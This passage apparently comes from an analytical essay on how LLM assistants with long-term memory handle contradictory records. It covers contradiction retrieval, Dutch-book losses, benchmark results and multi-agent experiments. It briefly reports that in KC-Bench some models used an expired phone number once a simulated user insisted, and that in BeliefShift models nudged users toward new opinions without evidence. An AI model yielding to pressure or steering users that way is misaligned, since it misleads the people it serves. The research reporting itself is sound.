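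Applying the formula to a whole store also takes little compute. Since (*v*ᵩ − *v*ₘ)² = *v*ₘ² + *v*ᵩ² − 2*v*ᵩ*v*ₘ, the software can store (*v*ₘ², 1, *v*ₘ) for each memory, multiply it entry by entry by (1, *v*ᵩ², −2*v*ᵩ), and add the results. In the example, this gives 25 + 4 − 20 = 9. An ordinary vector database can do this for every memory, so the software does not need to shortlist memories with a similarity search first.

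On the benchmark of edited Wikipedia sentences described earlier, where writing style gives no clue to which sentence is the contradiction, cosine similarity ranked the contradiction above the agreeing sentence for 1.2% of queries, SparseCL for 12.1% and MOLDCAST for 39.9%. Even MOLDCAST therefore ranked the agreeing sentence first for most queries. It also seems to have learned mainly to recognise numbers, which account for 61% of the edits. It treats 6 and 7 as just as contradictory as 6 and 90, so it might notice a change from 5 mg to 50 mg but also flag a contradiction when a user rounds their weight.

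Neither paper tested an assistant's memory. These methods would probably help most when many records in a store agree, such as the dozen about Seattle that can crowd out the one about Portland. They offer less for propagated conflicts, because both add their score to cosine similarity and learned from contradictions in which both statements were about the same subject. They have no obvious way to connect a record about a scorpion in a boot with one about living in Portland.

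### What the checks cost

CUPMem's check was the most thorough and among the most expensive. Chao and colleagues spent about $0.37 on each test case with CUPMem and about $0.02 with LightMem. Each case includes a long chat history and three questions, so the difference would be small for one person but large for a service with millions of users. Most saved memories probably conflict with nothing, but checking them costs money too. LightMem updates memories offline so the user doesn't have to wait, but until the updates run, the store contains both versions.

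Losing valid memories is a more serious problem. For example, a model that sees only "prefers coffee" and "prefers milk" may delete one of them, even though each is true at a different time of day. A small error rate adds up. If an agent saves 2,000 memories, compares each with ten others, and wrongly deletes a valid memory in one out of every thousand comparisons, it would lose about 20 valid memories.

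If the software deletes the marathon memory because of the sprain, raising *k* will not bring it back when the ankle has healed, and no later request can reveal that there was a conflict. Zep closes a fact instead of deleting it, and HiCoMER keeps the original beside the revised version, so an error can be reversed. But someone has to notice the error first, and nothing prompts a model that receives only the current version to look for the old one.

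## What it costs to leave inconsistencies unconfronted

An assistant can often keep contradictory memories for years with little harm if each task needs only one of them and its mistakes are easy to undo. The harm grows when the assistant makes promises to several people or builds a long plan on an outdated fact. The persistence claim concerns only how long an inconsistency lasts, so a developer could accept it and still decide the inconsistency isn't worth fixing.

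### The case for leaving them alone

Egan argues that a person with limited processing power is doing well if the right beliefs are available in the right place. Someone driving around Baltimore, for example, does not need their beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick. An assistant writing a birthday card likewise does not need to find out whether its records disagree about the user's employer. Checking everything would also take a lot of processing, as Cherniak argued of people, and each comparison could lead the assistant to delete a valid memory.

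Keeping memories apart can also limit the damage from a false one. Suppose an assistant wrongly infers from a single recipe request that the user is vegan. If it uses this memory only for recipes, the user gets some unsuitable dinner suggestions. If it changes its other memories to fit the mistake, it may also delete its record of the user's favourite steakhouse and stop recommending leather shoes. Egan argues that, for this reason, people who form some beliefs unreliably can be better off if their beliefs are fragmented. Similarly, an assistant that uses the user's correct home city for half its requests is better than one that uses the wrong city for all of them.

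Some apparent conflicts, such as instructions meant for different projects, should stay unresolved. Egan gives the example of a philosophy student who becomes convinced in a seminar that nothing causes anything, but still has to play billiards afterwards. It may be rational for the student to keep both this view and the ordinary belief in causes, and to use the first in the seminar and the second when playing billiards.

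The case for separating memories holds only if the boundaries are in the right places. Egan adds that someone in Baltimore who could recall only New Brunswick's streets would be doing very badly. A running plan needs the memory of the sprained ankle, so the case for separation doesn't apply to the runner.

### A sure loss from two reasonable trades

Suppose an agent trades for its user in tickets that pay $1 if a certain film wins an award. Its memory store contains an enthusiastic review of the film and a later report that the judges disliked it. In one context the software loads only the review, so the agent values a ticket at $0.70 and buys one at that price. In another it loads only the report, so the agent values a ticket at $0.30 and sells one at that price, which means it collects $0.30 now and owes $1 if the film wins.

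| | Film wins | Film loses |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket for $0.70 | +$0.30 | −$0.70 |
| Sells a ticket for $0.30 | −$0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Total | −$0.40 | −$0.40 |

The agent loses $0.40 whatever happens, although each trade was fair by its valuation at the time and the two valuations never appeared in the same context. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey pointed out that a cunning bettor could make one against anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

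Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that such a trap catches a logically competent agent only if the agent decides on the bets separately. An agent that considered the purchase and the sale together would see that the package loses $0.40 and refuse it. Rabinowicz therefore treats the betting argument as advice to keep one's beliefs consistent if one is going to make decisions one at a time. This weakens the case for local consistency, because an agent that handles each request in its own context avoids the work of considering everything together but also loses the protection that work would give.

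An agent can lose money even when it foresees how its valuations will change. Suppose that today, while it values the ticket at $0.70, the agent knows that tomorrow it will sell one for $0.30 no matter what it does now. Someone offers it a ticket for $0.69. Refusing would not prevent tomorrow's bad sale, and the ticket seems worth a cent more than its price, so the agent buys it and guarantees a loss of $0.39. The argument, which Rabinowicz credits to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, works whenever the later offer will come regardless of the earlier choice. A stored warning about its future valuations would therefore not prevent the loss. The agent would have to commit to its later decision in advance or make both decisions at once.

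The example needs someone who both buys from the agent and sells to it. That person doesn't have to know anything more about the film, but does have to discover which wording of the request produces which price. If the agent only buys, it may overpay, but its loss isn't guaranteed. A public market also offers some protection, because at a single market price of $0.50 the agent would buy in one context and sell in the other, losing only the fees.

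The loss is also limited to $0.40 per pair of tickets. It becomes serious when repeated, because a hundred pairs cost $40 and neither trade changes the store or makes the next pair less likely.

Another reply is that a set of bets need not be worth the sum of its parts. Rabinowicz compares bets to cutlery. A knife is more useful than a fork, but a knife and fork are more useful than two knives. So someone could accept each bet alone and still reject the package without being confused. But this reply does not help an agent that never considers the package.

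The philosopher David Christensen raised a different objection, noting that a bookmaker can also profit from two people who disagree. If one spouse is more pessimistic than the other about the weather, a bookmaker can drain their joint account, yet neither spouse need be irrational. The agent's two contexts are similar. The agent may have reasoned well in each context from the memories it was given there, but the user, whose money is at stake, bears any loss from the disagreement.

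In *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, Miller (2022) compares such couples to computer processors that must agree on a value but have received different ones. The fault does no lasting harm if a trusted process corrects it or if the processors have a reliable way to reach consensus. In the standard version of the problem, a group that votes needs at least four members to tolerate a single faulty one. Two contexts that disagree about a film, or about where the user lives, therefore need something from outside to settle the matter, such as a dated record or an answer from the user.

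### Measuring the losses

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could win from real models in this way. They gave each of 15 models a stock's past 60 daily returns and asked 14 questions about the next day, such as how likely the return was to fall in a certain range. They asked each question in a separate session with no access to the others, and did this for 100 combinations of stock and date. They calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar at stake. In the film example this profit is $0.20, because the agent loses $0.40 on two $1 tickets.

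The average ranged from about $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, which made Mistral about as inconsistent as the agent with the film tickets. In one set of answers, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. As with Lewis's beliefs about Princeton, any two of these numbers are compatible but all three together are not. A bettor who sold the model the combined ticket for $0.8167 and bought the other two from it for a total of $0.7833 would be $0.0334 ahead whatever happened.

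Every session about a stock contained the same returns, so none of these models had conflicting memories. Answering in separate sessions was enough to make their answers inconsistent. Chance was not the main cause, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B at once, its inconsistency fell almost to zero. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced inconsistency, but pairing questions with a looser logical connection increased it. So bringing related judgements into one context can remove a contradiction, but the effect depends on which judgements are combined. The results cover only stock returns, and nobody could trade on the answers.

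### Costs without a bookmaker

Many users will ask their assistant the same question in different words. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant remark, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a mention that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts significantly less consistent. Some remarks raised the inconsistency about tenfold. In an assistant with long-term memory, a change of wording can also change which memories the software loads. A runner might ask "Am I on track for the marathon?" and be told yes, then ask "Is it safe to run yet?" and be told no. If the runner wants to race, they can keep rewording the question until the assistant agrees.

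Promises to two people are harder to undo. In a test from *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), an assistant in a group chat promises Alice it will book a room called Maple for Friday once an agenda is final. Her colleague Bob then tells it not to. In one run, a model with an explicit policy for such cases asked Alice whether she still needed the room, told Bob that she did, and booked it when the agenda was ready.

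The model could do this because the promise and the objection reached it in the same chat. Suppose instead that Bob, in a private chat, asks the assistant to book Maple for Friday as soon as his budget is approved. If the assistant keeps its users' memories apart to protect their privacy, it will not retrieve its promise to Alice, whatever the value of *k*. The room calendar will not reveal the conflict either, because it shows Maple as free until one of the two conditions is met. The assistant can therefore promise the room to both of them without any sign of a conflict, and the person whose condition is met second will not get it.

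This differs from the failure in *Empty Commitments* (2026), where an agent promises something it has no means to do, perhaps because it will no longer be running when the time comes. Checking separately whether the assistant could keep each promise would approve both promises about Maple. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents on reconciling several people's needs, including by finding a meeting time after asking everyone when they are free. But in that task the agent is told to look for conflicting constraints, and an assistant handling Bob's simple request for a room is not.

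Plans suffer when an assistant makes parts of them in different contexts. If its store lists both Seattle and Portland as home, it might book a flight from Seattle in one session and parking at Portland's airport in another. Each booking makes sense alone, but they don't work together, and both may be nonrefundable. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes this as a common weakness in agents, which choose locally consistent actions but drift from the overall goal. It recommends storing high-level goals explicitly, which would help if the software loaded the goal for every step.

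Long tasks contain many such commitments. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must add a feature without silently breaking an earlier one. Its own tests used interactive stories, and the best models satisfied fewer than 14% of the commitments. However, a simulated player was deliberately straining the story, so the rate with ordinary users could be quite different.

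Whether checking for conflicts is worth the cost depends on what the assistant is about to do. Elga and Rayo treat further thinking as an option whose expected value an agent can compare with that of its other options. If a check costs one cent and would prevent a loss of $0.40, it pays for itself when more than one trade in 40 involves a conflict. If it would keep the assistant from buying a useless $400 flight, it pays for itself when more than one booking in 40,000 involves a conflict. So it makes sense to leave most of the memory store unchecked and search widely for conflicts before an expensive or irreversible action.

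### Experiments across sessions and between agents

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tested how well models follow a user's changing opinions. The test used 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, about health, politics, personal values and products. In some sessions the user contradicts a position they took in an earlier one. Human graders gave a model full credit for acknowledging the contradiction and trying to reconcile it, and partial credit for acknowledging it only implicitly.

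Seven GPT-4o-generation models scored between 0.51 and 0.74 when they received only the current session. When a search added the five most relevant earlier sessions, they scored between 0.58 and 0.81, an average gain of about 0.07. Retrieval did almost nothing to stop models from nudging users toward new opinions without evidence, with those scores changing by at most 0.03.

The gain fits the idea that a model needs both sides of a contradiction to confront it, but the scores without retrieval are suspiciously high. Without retrieval, a model can detect a conflict with an earlier session only if the user's words reveal it. Perhaps the simulated users often mentioned their earlier views, or the graders were lenient. Because the test concerns the user's opinions, it is also weak evidence about how often assistants contradict their own commitments.

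Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer experiment in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*. They planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 legal review tasks, for example by giving two different figures for the same quantity in different folders. The agents had to write a report on any warning signs, without being told about the conflicts. In some runs, a single agent did everything. In others, a lead agent was either allowed or required to delegate reading to worker agents with their own contexts. The table combines two runs with each of three models.

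| | Single agent | Workers optional | Workers required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| Report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

With compulsory workers, the team read more of the conflicting figures but flagged fewer of the conflicts. Most of the loss happened when workers reported to the lead, because they passed on both figures for only 35.2% of the pairs they had collectively read. A worker who reads only one of the conflicting revenue figures has no reason to question it, so each worker's summary can be accurate while the combined report omits the conflict.

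When the same worker had read both figures, the team flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, the team flagged 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. When both figures reached the lead, the lead flagged 72.2% of the conflicts in its report if one source had supplied both figures, but only 17.1% if they came from separate sources.

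These agents divided up documents and had no long-term memory store, so the experiment tests separate contexts rather than similarity search. The lead agent also had to delegate and couldn't read the documents itself, which may explain part of the difference. When delegation was optional, the lead could check the sources, and the teams did better than a single agent.

The result suggests that local consistency is not enough. A reader of the final report wants to know whether the company's accounts add up, and no single worker's folder has enough information to tell them.

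### When the world forces a confrontation

An assistant can also discover its own contradictions through their consequences. Once it has booked Maple for Alice, the calendar will reject the booking for Bob, and the error will appear in the same context as Bob's request. A user who gets directions to a vet in Seattle will probably complain about having moved to Portland. Neither case requires the assistant to retrieve both memories or to have checked them when it saved them. This feedback is a real objection to the claim that conflicts persist, because it limits how long some of them can last.

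It works best when the consequences are quick and obvious. The runner may follow an unsuitable plan for weeks before the ankle gets worse, and for a forgotten allergy, the first feedback could be an allergic reaction. The agent with the film tickets would see $0.40 missing from its account, but losing bets are common. Someone would have to compare the two trades to see that the loss was certain from the start.

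Feedback can also push the assistant toward the wrong memory. In a task from *KC-Bench* (2026), a database returned a valid phone number and an old one marked "Not in Use". Some models correctly concluded that the old number had expired. But when a simulated user kept insisting on the old number, models including GPT-5.1 used it in the next step of the task. *KC-Bench* recommends fixed safeguards before an agent contacts anyone based on such a correction.

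Even a correct complaint usually fixes only one case. After hearing about Portland, the assistant will probably find a vet there, and it may save the new address. But *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when software stores the same fact in two sessions, nothing links the copies, so updating one doesn't change the other. A dozen records that mention Seattle could remain after the complaint and affect the answer to the next request. Similarly, if the trading agent's owner corrects its valuation of one film, its valuations of the others don't change.

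The assistant may also have drawn conclusions from the old address. Egan notes that people who give up a belief may keep some of what they inferred from it. The store might still contain "commutes by ferry" and "prefers the clinic in Ballard", a Seattle neighbourhood, though neither record names Seattle. To correct these too, the software would have to respond to the complaint by searching for everything the move could affect, as CUPMem does when it looks for old memories under related headings.
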